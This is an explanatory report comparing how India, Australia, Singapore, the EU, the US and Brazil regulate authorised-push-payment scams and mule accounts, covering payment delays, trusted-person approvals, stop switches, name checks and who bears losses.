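In 2024, a Reserve Bank subsidiary built MuleHunter.AI, a tool for detecting mule accounts. The same subsidiary is working on a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform, which was still a prototype in April 2026. The platform would give the sending bank a risk score for the payee before each payment goes through. Helen's bank had no such information about Callum's account when she paid him. Brazil's central bank was developing a similar score.

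### The case for making people wait

The April paper proposed four options, which firms could combine. The first was the one-hour wait on transfers of ₹10,000 or more between accounts. Suppose Asha, a retired teacher of 72, gets a video call from a man in police uniform. He says that her name has come up in a money-laundering case, that she is under "digital arrest" and must stay on the call, and that she must transfer ₹300,000 to an account for verification. This scam led to more than 21,900 complaints and losses of over ₹6.47 billion between January and August 2026, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026), or about ₹295,000 per complaint.

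Asha's bank would provisionally debit her account and hold the money for an hour, during which she could cancel. If the payment looked unusual, the bank would explain why and ask her to confirm again. If she did, it would have to make the payment. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would go through as before.

The Reserve Bank argued that fraudsters rely on urgency and constant pressure to keep victims from thinking, and that a pause interrupts that pressure. It offered no trial or data to show that an hour is enough. The idea is plausible for a scam that lasts a single phone call, but weaker for a digital arrest, in which the caller may keep the victim on the line for days, and for an investment scam, in which the victim feels no pressure and would willingly wait.

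The one-hour delay also has a benefit that doesn't depend on the victim's state of mind. Because the money hasn't left the bank, a cancellation recovers all of it, whereas a freeze in Brazil recovers only what the gang hasn't already moved. The paper also discusses a delay at the payee's end as a second line of defence, but recommends the payer's end because it would be easier to build.

The foreign precedents were more limited than India's proposal. The paper cites the UK's 72-hour hold on suspicious payments and a May 2024 package from Sweden's banks, which let each bank design its own cooling-off period. India's delay would have applied to every transfer above the threshold between individuals and small businesses. It would have slowed honest payments, but it would also have removed the need for the judgement that Brazilian banks have applied unevenly.

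The threshold involves a similar trade-off. Transfers above ₹10,000 account for about 98.5% of the money reported lost, and the paper says elsewhere that frauds above ₹50,000 account for nearly 92%. A ₹50,000 threshold would therefore have covered only about 6.5 percentage points less of the losses, and would have left many more honest payments instant. Fraudsters could get around either threshold because it applies to each payment separately. A caller could ask Asha for thirty payments of just under ₹10,000, a tactic fraudsters in Britain have already used.

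The Reserve Bank listed its own objections to the delay. Banks would have to rebuild their systems to queue and cancel payments, customers might not understand why some payments waited and others didn't, and a delay conflicts with the purpose of an instant service. The most serious objection was that a fraudster could talk the victim into using an exemption. The paper proposed a 24-hour wait before a customer could change their trusted person, but no wait before an exemption took effect, so a fraudster could have the victim set one up and send the money during the same call.

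### A second person, a ceiling and a switch

The second option was to require a trusted person, chosen by the customer, to approve transfers above ₹50,000. Banks would apply this automatically to people aged 70 or over and people with disabilities, who could opt out after a 24-hour wait. Others could sign up. If Asha had named her daughter, the request would have gone to someone who wasn't on the call with the false policeman. This seems to me the best protection against a digital arrest, because it doesn't depend on the victim changing her mind.

 

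The paper's objection was legal, because the trusted person could block payments from an account in which they had no stake. A slow approver would also delay a hospital deposit as much as a scam payment, and a relative who wants to control an older person's money would gain a new way to do it.

The third option targeted mule accounts. Each bank would cap what an account could receive at ₹2.5 million a year or less until the customer had shown a genuine need for more. Money above the cap would appear in the account, but the customer couldn't use it until the bank was satisfied that the payment was genuine. If the customer failed to satisfy the bank within about 30 days, the money would go back to the sender.

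The ₹2.5 million ceiling is the only one of the four options that would have placed a lasting restriction on the receiving account. It would also have covered existing accounts, which is important because most of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were more than a year old. But the ceiling would allow eight payments the size of Asha's, and a gang that rents accounts cheaply can rent another when one reaches the limit. A family selling a plot of land would hit the ceiling with a single payment.

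The fourth option would give customers controls like those Indian cardholders have had since 2020. Customers could turn each payment channel on or off, set their own limits, and use a "kill switch" to stop all digital payments at once, as customers in Singapore can. The Reserve Bank acknowledged that such controls may fail when a criminal has temporary control of the customer's phone. It also asked whether new accounts should start with digital payments turned off.

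### What survived in the November draft

The Reserve Bank took comments until 8 May. It published the draft on 23 November and is accepting comments on it until 14 December 2026 (MK, 2026, *RBI draft*). Most of the rules would take effect on 1 July 2027, though banks could adopt them earlier.

| | April 2026 paper | November 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour delay | Compulsory from ₹10,000, with exemptions the payer can choose | Dropped, according to press reports |
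| Trusted person | Automatic for over-70s and people with disabilities, above ₹50,000 | Voluntary for anyone, above a sum the customer chooses; not for UPI |
| Ceiling on incoming money | Up to ₹2.5 million a year without further checks | Absent from press accounts |
| Switch and limits | Banks would offer them | Banks must offer them |

Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), citing other reports, reports that the Reserve Bank dropped the compulsory delay. The passages of the draft quoted in IANS's *RBI proposes 'Stop Switch' for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) are consistent with this, since the only one-hour period in them is the time a trusted person has to answer. The Reserve Bank could still bring back a delay in a separate rule, because the April paper never tied the four options to a single set of directions.

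The Reserve Bank says the draft reflects feedback on its April paper, but press accounts don't explain why it abandoned the delay or say how many replies it received. The Reserve Bank's own list of objections suggests some likely reasons, mainly the cost to banks and the conflict with instant payment. The UK's regulator did publish a count of replies when it cut its refund cap.

The kill switch became a "stop switch", which would block new payments started by the customer, new payment mandates, and attempts to register the account on a new UPI app. Payments under existing mandates, loan instalments and bank charges would still go out, and money could still come in. Turning payments back on would need authentication at least as strong as that required to turn them off.

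Customers could also set limits per payment, per recipient, per channel or per day, or close a channel during certain hours. For example, a customer who set a daily limit of ₹20,000 for one recipient could not send that person more than that in a day, even if the bank's limit were higher (Yadav, 2026, *RBI Eyes 'Stop Switch' For Bank Accounts*).

One part of the draft would protect customers without requiring them to act. Digital channels on new accounts would start switched off. The bank would need the customer's consent and a fresh identity check to turn them on, and it would limit transfers for the first 24 hours. This should make newly opened mule accounts a little less convenient, but it wouldn't affect the accounts that hundreds of millions of people already hold.

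According to Yadav, the draft also leaves out several kinds of bank, including small finance banks, payments banks and regional rural banks. Their customers would have to wait for separate rules or go without any.

### Do optional tools reach the people who need them?

A stop switch suits customers who know that something is wrong, for example because their phone is missing. But Asha believes she is obeying the police, and the man on the call would tell her not to touch the switch. The Reserve Bank says account takeovers are now negligible, so the switch works best against the type of fraud that India has least of. It could still save part of the money if a victim realises the truth between payments.

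The trusted-person check would help Asha only if she had set it up before the call. In April the Reserve Bank proposed turning it on for everyone over 70 unless they opted out, but in November it proposed making it opt-in. Few people sign up for protection against a scam they don't expect to fall for, and those who do are likely to be the more careful ones. The argument for opt-in is that most people over 70 manage their money well, and an automatic rule would have reduced their autonomy by making all of them ask permission or wait a day to turn it off.

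Leaving UPI out makes the check easy to avoid. If Asha's daughter has to approve a bank transfer, the caller can tell Asha to use UPI instead and send ₹100,000 a day, the usual limit between individuals, for three days. Asha could prevent this by also setting a low UPI limit, but she would have to do so in advance, and raising the limit would have to take time, as it does on Pix. The Indian draft lets banks add a cooling-off period when a customer turns payments back on, but doesn't require it. That waiting period is the only part that helps a victim who can pass every identity check because she is the real customer.

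The strongest argument for the compulsory delay is that it would have applied to Asha without her having to prepare. But under the April paper's design, she could have waived it during the call. A better version would have made each exemption wait a day before taking effect, so that rent and family payments stayed instant while payments to a stranger's account were delayed. The Reserve Bank asked in April whether exemptions should cover payments, payees or both, so it was at least close to considering this when it changed course.

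### Who should bear the loss?

In an editorial, Business Standard welcomed the draft but argued that customer controls can't deal with coercion or with mule accounts that fraudsters empty before anyone processes a complaint. It wanted banks to detect unusual payments in real time, freeze money quickly and compensate victims when the banks' own failures contributed to the loss. The Indian Supreme Court, hearing a digital-arrest case, had recently pressed for similar measures. It wanted banks to suspend payments that don't fit a customer's past behaviour and to pay when poor diligence adds to the loss. The UK Supreme Court took a much narrower view of a bank's duty in Mrs Philipp's case.

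On 31 July 2026 the Reserve Bank told banks to let customers report fraud inside their apps and to pass each report on to the receiving firm instantly, according to Outlook Money. This is close to Brazil's dispute button, and it targets the delay between the victim's call and the freeze. The November draft would also widen the meaning of "negligence by a bank" to include failing to send alerts, act promptly on a complaint, apply the limits a customer has set, or block a channel after repeated failed logins. This part would start earlier, on 1 January 2027.

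These duties are specific enough for a customer to prove a breach, but none of them would help Asha much. Her bank could send every alert, honour every setting and still pay the false policeman's mule. The Supreme Court had in mind a bank's failure to notice that a retired teacher has never before sent ₹300,000 to a stranger, and the list, as the press describes it, does not include that failure.

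The Reserve Bank's wider liability rules, completed in June 2026, also take effect on 1 January 2027, according to its release that month. They extend the old protection for unauthorised payments to other kinds of fraud. Customers owe nothing when the bank was at fault, and the bank must reverse the payment without loss of interest, according to ELP's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026).

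The rules also create a compensation scheme for small losses. In the version for payments banks, it compensates only victims who lost ₹50,000 or less, and the Reserve Bank, the victim's bank and the receiving bank share the cost, according to RegAlert's *Reserve Bank of India (Payments Banks* (2026).

The average UPI fraud loss, around ₹8,000, falls within the limit, so the scheme would help many people. But frauds above ₹50,000 make up nearly 92% of reported losses, so the scheme can cover at most about 8% of the money lost. The UK's cap, by contrast, excludes only part of the very largest losses.

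The effect on banks will probably be small as well. British firms cut the scam money they received once they owed half of every refund. An Indian bank that holds a mule account will owe only a share of the compensation for losses of up to ₹50,000, and nothing under the scheme for a loss as large as Asha's. PTI's *RBI proposes stronger safeguards for customers in digital banking frauds* reports that the March draft ran the scheme for one year, after which the Reserve Bank would review it, aiming to raise the banks' share and cut or end its own. A bank's spending on mule detection will depend more on the size of that share, and on whether the ₹50,000 limit rises with it, than on anything in the November draft.

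## What did Australia, Singapore, the EU and the United States do?

The UK splits the cost of a refund between two payment firms, and India will compensate some small losses from a shared scheme. Neither country makes the telecoms company that delivered the scammer's text or the website that ran the fake advertisement pay. Singapore has made telecoms companies liable for some losses since December 2024, and Australia plans to extend liability to online platforms too. The EU began with checks on payees' names and has agreed on wider refunds. The US has left most decisions to the banks.

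| | Main rule | Start date | Who pays when a customer is tricked into paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Scams Prevention Framework | Most duties on 31 March 2027 | Companies that broke a duty, in equal shares |
| Singapore | Shared Responsibility Framework | 16 December 2024 | Usually the customer, because the framework covers only unauthorised phishing payments |
| EU | Instant Payments Regulation | Name check on 9 October 2025 in the euro area | Usually the customer, unless a bank mishandled the name check |
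| US | Zelle's own refund policy | 30 June 2023 | The customer, except in some impersonation scams |

### Australia: a fall in losses before the law

Australians reported these losses to scams, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026):

| Year | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| 2021 | A$1.8 billion |
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion |
| 2024 | A$2.0 billion |
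| 2025 | A$2.2 billion |

The figures cover scams involving any payment method, including cards and cryptocurrency. The centre combines reports made to five organisations and tries to remove duplicates, which reduced the 2025 total by A$438 million.

Australia's scam losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act only in February 2025, so the Act's duties cannot explain the fall. But telecoms companies had been blocking scam calls under an industry code since 2020, the government opened the National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023, and banks made voluntary commitments under a Scam-Safe Accord. Nobody has separated the effects of these measures, and some companies may have acted early because they expected a law.

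The 2025 increase is also hard to interpret. Losses to investment scams, the costliest kind, fell by 11%, as did losses to romance and remote-access scams, though by different amounts. But losses in the "other" category rose by A$290 million, more than the overall increase. This could reflect new kinds of scam or a change in how organisations label scams. Reports involving a loss rose by 11%, while the median loss reported to Scamwatch, the government's reporting service, fell from A$500 to A$400.

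### A name check, seven years late

Australia's New Payments Platform has shown payers the recipient's name since its launch in 2018, but at first only if they used a payment key. Most of that gap closed in July 2025, when banks began introducing Confirmation of Payee for payments to ordinary account numbers. Commonwealth Bank had already built its own check, the first from an Australian bank, which warned customers if the details of a first-time payment didn't look right, according to CommBank (2025).

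The check runs the first time a customer pays an account. If the name matches, the customer sees it and confirms. If the name is close, such as "John Smyth" for "John Smith", the customer also sees the real name. If the name is wrong and the account belongs to an individual, the customer gets a warning but no name, to protect the account holder's privacy. Banks spent A$100 million on the system, according to *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026) from Australian Payments Plus, the industry company that built it.

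By July 2026 Australians had used the check more than 150 million times. One institution reported that customers had abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" result (Australian Payments Plus, *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year*, 2026). A little over 10,000 of those payments, about 2%, were going to accounts on the industry's list of suspected criminal accounts.

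The other 98% probably include many typing errors, along with some mule accounts that nobody had reported yet. Some customers will have corrected the name and then paid. The number of scams the check stopped is therefore below 570,000 and may be above 10,000. The company that sells the service chose these figures, which come from one institution.

Westpac says its customers have lost less over the past year to payment redirection scams, in which a criminal changes the bank details on a genuine bill. A name check should catch them, though NAB, one of the banks offering the check, said it was "not a silver bullet". National losses to these scams rose by 9% in 2025, but the check existed for only half that year and many smaller banks joined late, so the 2026 figures will be a much better test.

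### Who will pay under the Australian framework

The framework requires companies to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. The government applied it to banks, telecoms companies and large online platforms on 28 May 2026, according to Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026). Most duties begin on 31 March 2027, and rules on sharing scam intelligence should follow by the end of that year. Companies risk a penalty of up to A$50 million for each breach of the framework, and victims can sue for damages, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

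Codes for each industry set out the detailed duties. The government published drafts in May 2026, and Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) outlines them. Banks would have to identify payments with a high risk of being scams and act before the money leaves the banking system, whether they are sending or receiving it. Platforms would have to verify new users and advertisers, and check advertisements before publishing them. Telecoms companies would face extra duties on services that can hide a scammer's origin, such as bulk texts and calls from abroad that use Australian numbers.

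A company pays if it broke a duty, and if several did, they share the loss equally. Suppose Tom sees a fake investment advertisement on a social network and sends A$9,000 from his bank to a mule account at another bank. If the social network and both banks broke their duties, each pays him A$3,000.

| Who broke a duty | Platform pays | Tom's bank pays | Mule's bank pays | Tom bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
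| All three | A$3,000 | A$3,000 | A$3,000 | A$0 |
| The platform and the mule's bank | A$4,500 | A$0 | A$4,500 | A$0 |
| Only Tom's bank | A$0 | A$9,000 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Nobody | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 | A$9,000 |

A bank with one small lapse would therefore pay as much as a platform that ran the advertisement for months. Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) defends the equal split on the grounds that it avoids long arguments about relative fault. Companies could agree on different shares in exceptional cases. They couldn't reduce Tom's refund by blaming a company outside the framework, such as a small website, which sensibly protects him.

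The last row shows the big difference from the UK, where Tom would normally get his money back whether or not anyone had broken a rule. An Australian bank that follows its code owes nothing, so its incentive to prevent scams depends on how demanding the code is. The draft's central phrase, payments with "a high risk of being, or facilitating, a scam", leaves a lot to judgement, and Treasury asked companies whether its meaning was clear. Brazil has had the same problem with "suspicion" of fraud on Pix.

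For small losses, the government prefers something closer to the British approach. It wants companies to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, because investigating them could cost more than the loss. If Tom had lost A$2,400, the three companies might each pay A$800 without anyone looking for a breach. Most Australian scam complaints involve less than A$3,000, though together they account for a small fraction of the money lost. The proposal is ministerial guidance, which companies must consider. Treasury was still asking whether customers should bear an excess.

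Twelve consumer and community organisations called the package "weak and confusing" in the Consumer Action Law Centre's *Joint Consumer Submission* (2026), after what they counted as almost five years of promises. CHOICE's *Scams getting worse where new protections won't apply* adds that criminals are moving towards online contact methods the framework does not cover. These criticisms are not independent, because CHOICE, a consumer organisation, co-wrote the joint submission. The worry about criminals moving to uncovered methods is still fair, since fraudsters in Britain seem to have moved towards payments outside the refund rule.

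### What Australian victims can do in the meantime

Australians can already complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), a free service that settles disputes with financial firms. Since 12 March 2026, AFCA has been able to examine the part played by receiving banks and mule accounts (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). A victim like Helen could ask it to look at Callum's bank as well as her own. AFCA received 6,706 scam complaints in the year to June 2026, up 12%. From March 2027 it will also hear complaints against telecoms companies and platforms.

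In June 2026 the Federal Court ordered HSBC's Australian bank to pay a penalty of A$35 million over its handling of unauthorised payments, according to ASIC's *Federal Court orders $35 million penalty against HSBC for scam protection failures* (2026). ASIC, the corporate regulator, brought the case. HSBC admitted that it took an average of 144 days to investigate customers' reports and did not apply the industry code's rules on who should bear a loss. By the time of the order, it had paid about A$21.5 million in compensation.

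The judge found that HSBC had put scam controls on some of its payment systems but had left the key controls off transfers between its own customers, where most of the losses occurred. The British refund rule also excludes transfers between customers of the same bank.

### Singapore: a queue of companies

In December 2021 criminals sent text messages that appeared to come from OCBC, a Singaporean bank, and emptied the accounts of hundreds of its customers. OCBC refunded them in full. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, called this a one-off gesture that set no precedent, according to Borneo Bulletin's *OCBC goodwill payouts a one-off gesture, do not set general precedent*. Later victims could not count on a refund unless a rule required one.

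In Singapore, MAS and the media regulator proposed the Shared Responsibility Framework in October 2023 and put it into effect on 16 December 2024. It lists specific duties for banks and telecoms companies and sets the order in which they are assessed, starting with the bank. If the bank failed any of its duties, it compensates the victim in full, according to a minister's answer reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Ensuring Government’s Shared Responsibility Framework for Equitable Sharing of Losses* (2023). If the bank met all its duties, the telecoms company is assessed next. If that company also met its duties, the customer bears the loss.

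Suppose Mei, who has S$45,000 in her account, gets a text about an undelivered parcel. She follows the link to a fake website and enters her bank login and a passcode. A thief uses them to set up her banking app on his phone and sends S$30,000 to a mule account.

1. **The bank.** It had to block high-risk activity for 12 hours after the thief activated the app's security token, and tell Mei at once about the activation and about the payment. It also had to give her a way to report fraud at any hour and a "kill switch" to block her own account. If it failed to send the payment alert, for instance, it owes her S$30,000.
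2. **The telecoms company.** Texts that show a sender's name, not a number, may come only through authorised channels, and the company must block the rest. It must also scan texts for links that appear in a database of malicious sites, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). If the link was in the database and the text got through anyway, the company owes Mei S$30,000.
3. **Mei.** If the link was new and the bank sent every alert, she loses the money, though the bank may still choose to help her.

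Banks gained a fifth duty on 16 June 2025. If an account holding at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within a day, the bank must block or hold the payments for at least 24 hours, according to a Straits Times article by Tham (2024). If Mei had started with S$60,000 and the thief had taken S$40,000, her bank would have had to block or hold the payments. The duty doesn't cover her balance of S$45,000, although losing S$30,000 matters just as much to her.

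A thief could also get around the threshold by spreading the theft over two days. He could take S$29,000 of the S$60,000 on the first day, which is just under half. The duty would not apply to the remaining S$31,000 because the balance would be too small, so he could take that the next day unless the bank's other checks caught him.

The telecoms duties also have a gap, because they cover only ordinary text messages. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes fake courier messages sent through Apple's iMessage, which travels over the internet. If Mei's message had come that way, the telecoms company would have had no text message to filter.

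### Why most Singaporean victims fall outside the queue

The framework covers unauthorised payments that result from phishing. Helen and Asha, who made their payments themselves, would get nothing under it. In the first half of 2026, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of reported scams in Singapore. Phishing caused S$9.6 million of losses, about 2% of the total, and some of that money was lost through cards.

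MAS gave its reasons for limiting banks' duties in its *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). It argued that a payment made by a deceived customer looks much like any other, and that a substantial number of the payments banks flag turn out to be genuine. The 24-hour hold had already inconvenienced honest customers. These are real problems, but they count more strongly against compulsory holds than against refunds. The UK makes firms refund customers for authorised scams and lets each firm decide which payments to stop.

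Singapore deals with authorised scams mainly in other ways. Under the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, the police can order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to pay a scammer, even if that person insists on paying. This would help Asha if a bank or relative alerted the police while she was on the call. Because this is a strong power to use on an adult who has done nothing wrong, the orders are temporary.

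Customers can also lock part of their savings with a feature called MoneyLock, so that neither they nor a thief with their login can reach the money through digital banking. Unlike the kill switch, MoneyLock can help a customer who suspects nothing. A caller who wanted Asha's locked savings would have to get her to unlock them in person, which takes time and may put her in front of a bank employee. But like India's proposed trusted person, MoneyLock protects only people who set it up in advance.

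In June 2026 MAS and the banks stopped personal customers from using nicknames on PayNow, because scammers had picked ones that made them look like a genuine person or organisation. Major banks have also begun sending an in-app alert when they phone a customer. One British bank credits a similar sign with a large fall in impersonation scams.

### Are Singapore's losses really falling?

Singaporeans lost S$913.1 million to scams in 2025, 17.9% less than in 2024, and the number of cases fell 27.6%, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). Losses in the first half of 2026 were S$410.6 million, also 17.9% less than in the same period of 2025.

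The 2026 fall will probably shrink as the police revise their figures. They first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, according to ScamShield's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), but have since raised that to S$500.2 million, an increase of almost 10%. If the 2026 figure rises by the same proportion, it will reach about S$450 million, a fall of 10% from 2025, which would still be a good result.

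The framework can account for only a small part of the S$89.6 million fall in losses between the two half-years. Phishing losses fell by S$20.4 million, while losses to people posing as government officials, most of which the framework doesn't cover, fell by S$42.1 million. The police credit a wide set of measures, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation and limits on the services that known offenders can use. Because the authorities introduced these measures together, the totals can't show which of them worked.

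But losses from email scams in which criminals pose as a company's supplier or boss nearly tripled, to S$57.3 million. Police also report that scammers posing as officials still ask victims to hand over cash, gold or luxury watches in person, which controls on bank transfers cannot stop.

### The European Union: names first, refunds later

Since October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required euro-area banks to check that the payee's name matches the account on both ordinary and instant euro transfers, so a scammer can't avoid the check by asking for a slower payment. Banks in EU countries outside the euro have until July 2027 to comply.

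Payers who go ahead after a mismatch warning usually can't claim the refund that banks owe when they mishandle the check. This is fair to someone who ignored the warning out of impatience, but a scammer can prepare a victim to ignore it by saying that the company uses a different trading name.

The regulation also lets customers set their own limit on instant payments, per day or per payment. Banks must let them change it at any time before they pay, so a European on the phone with a scammer posing as a bank employee can raise the limit during the call. On Pix, the payment firm reviews requests to raise the limit.

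The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported €4.2 billion of payment fraud in the European Economic Area in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Those totals include cards and other payments as well as transfers. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on fraudulent transfers, largely because many had authorised the payments themselves. These figures predate the compulsory name check, so they are a baseline for judging its effect.

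The European Parliament and the member states agreed on the terms of a wider Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It makes payment firms liable when they lack proper fraud controls. Customers who pay a scammer posing as their bank would also get a full refund if they report the fraud to the police and the bank. Helen's caller claimed to work in her bank's fraud department, so she would qualify. Asha's caller claimed to be a policeman, so she would have to show that her bank had failed in some way.

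The distinction makes some sense because a bank can act against people who imitate it, for example by showing in its app whether it is really calling, but has little influence over people who imitate the police. The distinction will still look arbitrary to two victims who lost the same sum to the same gang. The agreement also lets payment firms recover money from online platforms that knew about fraudulent content and left it up, which is close to the Australian idea. The rules have a transition period, so they cannot have influenced any of the losses above.

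### The United States: rules the banks wrote

US federal refund rules don't cover scams in which the victim authorises the payment, so protection on Zelle depends on the network's rules. Early Warning Services, which runs Zelle and is owned by seven large banks, changed those rules on 30 June 2023. Banks in the network now have to refund victims of some impersonation scams, such as those in which the caller poses as a bank or a government agency.

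This policy went further than the law, but a private network can write, interpret and withdraw its own rules. Early Warning Services didn't publish the full criteria, arguing that criminals might exploit them, so a customer who is refused has little to cite in an appeal. The policy also covers only impersonation, which excludes someone who pays for a puppy that doesn't exist.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to impose more through the courts. On 20 December 2024 it sued Early Warning Services, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. It alleged that the defendants had rushed Zelle out without effective safeguards, and that customers of the three banks had lost more than $870 million over its first seven years. It also alleged that criminals could move from one bank to another because the banks didn't share what they knew. The companies denied wrongdoing.

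The Bureau dropped the case on 4 March 2025, after a change of president and of its own leadership, and it cannot bring the same claims again. No court tested the evidence or decided the question that mattered most to other networks, which was whether launching a payment service with weak protection could itself break consumer law.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, repeated much of this argument in August 2025 when she sued Early Warning Services in state court. She alleged that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion through Zelle between 2017 and 2023, and that the company had developed basic safeguards in 2019 but didn't adopt them for years. The second claim will be more damaging if she proves it, because it would show that the company could have protected users sooner and chose to delay. Early Warning Services rejects the allegations and says that more than 99.9% of Zelle payments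 involve no report of fraud. Losses could still be very large, because the network carried over $1 trillion in 2024.

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. They sent about $2.1 billion of that by bank transfer or payment, more than by any other method. The Commission does not publish a fraud rate for instant payments.

FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, lets banks choose which safeguards to use. A bank can keep its own list of blocked accounts, set a payment limit below the network's maximum, and accept a suspicious payment but hold the money while it investigates. Pix, by contrast, requires firms to make a similar hold. The Federal Reserve has since added thresholds that banks can set for the value and number of a customer's payments.

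Over the same period it raised the network's maximum from $500,000 to $1 million and then, in November 2025, to $10 million. Companies wanted to make larger payments, and a bank that doesn't want the risk can keep its own limit low. But together the two changes make a customer's protection depend more on which bank they use.

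## How quickly did regulators respond, and did early protection help?

Brazil's central bank capped night-time Pix payments less than eleven months after launch, while British banks had no legal duty to refund scam victims until Faster Payments was more than sixteen years old. The table shows how long each country took, leaving out FedNow, which opened only in 2023. Unless noted, the dates concern scams in which the victim authorised the payment. "By" means that officials or firms had clearly acted by that date but may have started earlier.

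| System | Launch | First official notice | First control added | First binding rule on losses | First independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments (UK) | May 2008 | 2016 | May 2019, voluntary refund code | October 2024 | July 2026 |
| UPI (India) | August 2016 | By November 2024 | By June 2025 | January 2027, small losses only | None known |
| Zelle (US) | June 2017 | By December 2024 | By June 2023, the network's own refund policy | None | None known |
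| PayNow (Singapore) | July 2017 | Soon after December 2021 | By December 2024 | December 2024, phishing only | None known |
| Euro instant transfers | November 2017 | 2022 | October 2025, name check | October 2025, mishandled name checks only | None known |
| NPP (Australia) | February 2018 | By 2020 | By 2020, blocking of scam calls | March 2027 | None known |
| Pix (Brazil) | November 2020 | Before launch | October 2021, night limit | November 2020, only for a firm's own failures | None known |

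How long regulators took to respond depends on the date you count from. The UK's refund rule came 16 years and 4 months after launch, but eight years after Which? made a complaint that the regulator had to answer.

Brazil was the quickest to add a control, but it has never made firms refund victims as the UK does. It introduced its return mechanism, MED, a year after launch, and added tracing beyond the first account after five and a half years. Tracing has worked since 11 May 2026, according to a central bank statement reported in Jornal de Brasília, *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026).

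Brazil also had the advantage of launching Pix twelve years after the UK launched Faster Payments, when it could study other countries' scams. But India and the euro area also launched years after the UK and were much slower to respond, so a late start can't fully explain Brazil's faster response.

### What a two-year delay costs

A delay matters more when a system is growing quickly. These yearly totals are from Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025), with a running total added.

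| Year | Pix payments (billion) | Total since launch (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2021 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 24.0 | 33.6 |
| 2023 | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| 2024 | 63.4 | 138.7 |
| 2025 | 79.8 | 218.5 |

Delaying a control from the end of 2021 to the end of 2023 would have left 65.7 billion Pix payments without it, 24.0 billion in 2022 and 41.7 billion in 2023. That is seven times the 9.4 billion payments made in Pix's first full year. Brazilians made more Pix payments in 2022 than in all the earlier years together, and did so again in 2023.

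Nearly all of those 65.7 billion payments were genuine, so the figure measures exposure, not harm. Pix users lost R$4.941 billion to fraud in 2024, 70% more than in 2023, according to central bank figures in Tribuna de Minas. The 2023 loss was therefore about R$2.9 billion, or R$170 for every R$1 million sent. Pix moved R$28 trillion in 2022 and 2023, so at that rate users lost about R$4.8 billion over the two years. A control that stopped a tenth of the fraud would have saved about R$480 million. One that stopped a hundredth would have saved R$48 million, which might not have covered the cost of building it.

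Brazilians made 208.9 billion Pix payments from 2022 to 2025, while MED could not trace money past the first account that received it. Not all of that exposure was avoidable, because tracing took time to build. The working group started in June 2024, and the full system was running 23 months later. If the work had begun when MED launched in November 2021, tracing could have been ready around October 2023, in time for the 143.2 billion payments of 2024 and 2025.

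### What set the pace?

Brazil and the UK both took longer to decide to build the control than to build it. Brazil waited 31 months before starting work on tracing. In the UK, Parliament changed the law almost seven years after the Which? complaint, and the refund rule took effect 15 months later.

Brazil decides faster partly because its central bank both writes the rules and runs the system. One department regulates Pix and another operates the settlement system, according to Banco Central do Brasil's settlement report for 2024. When thieves attacked payment firms in 2025, the central bank could set a R$15,000 cap and enforce it through its own settlement system. The UK's regulator could not require refunds until Parliament passed an Act.

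A paper on the website of Brazil's lower house of Congress, the Câmara dos Deputados, lists governance problems with this arrangement, in which the same body creates a payment system and regulates it. The last column of the table suggests that one such problem is a lack of independent evaluation. Only the UK has an independent evaluation, and a separate regulator commissioned it. The closest Brazilian equivalent may be the São Paulo state legislature's inquiry into Pix scams and card cloning, which questioned a central bank official about fraud prevention (Assembleia Legislativa de São Paulo, 2023), but legislators can't measure at a hearing whether a control worked. To its credit, the central bank has published some of its own poor results, including MED's 9.3% recovery rate.

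Running the system doesn't guarantee speed either. The Federal Reserve operates FedNow and still leaves most safeguards to the banks.

Regulators also responded only as quickly as their data allowed. Every formal fraud notice on Pix passes through the central bank's directory, so the bank could see how little money was returned and why. The UK regulator had no proper count of scams in 2016. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the EU's banking authority (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), has full country coverage only from the first half of 2022, when euro instant transfers had already been running for four years.

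Analysing payments across the whole network also reveals fraud that no single bank can see. Pay.UK ran a trial in which three companies searched a year of past British payments for suspicious patterns. PIE task force's *Enhancing Cross-Border Payments* (2026), a study by an industry group that works with central banks, reports that the trial improved fraud detection by 40% on average. There were five false alarms for every fraud caught. Pay.UK announced the results in May 2024, although the payment records it needed had been accumulating since the system launched in 2008.

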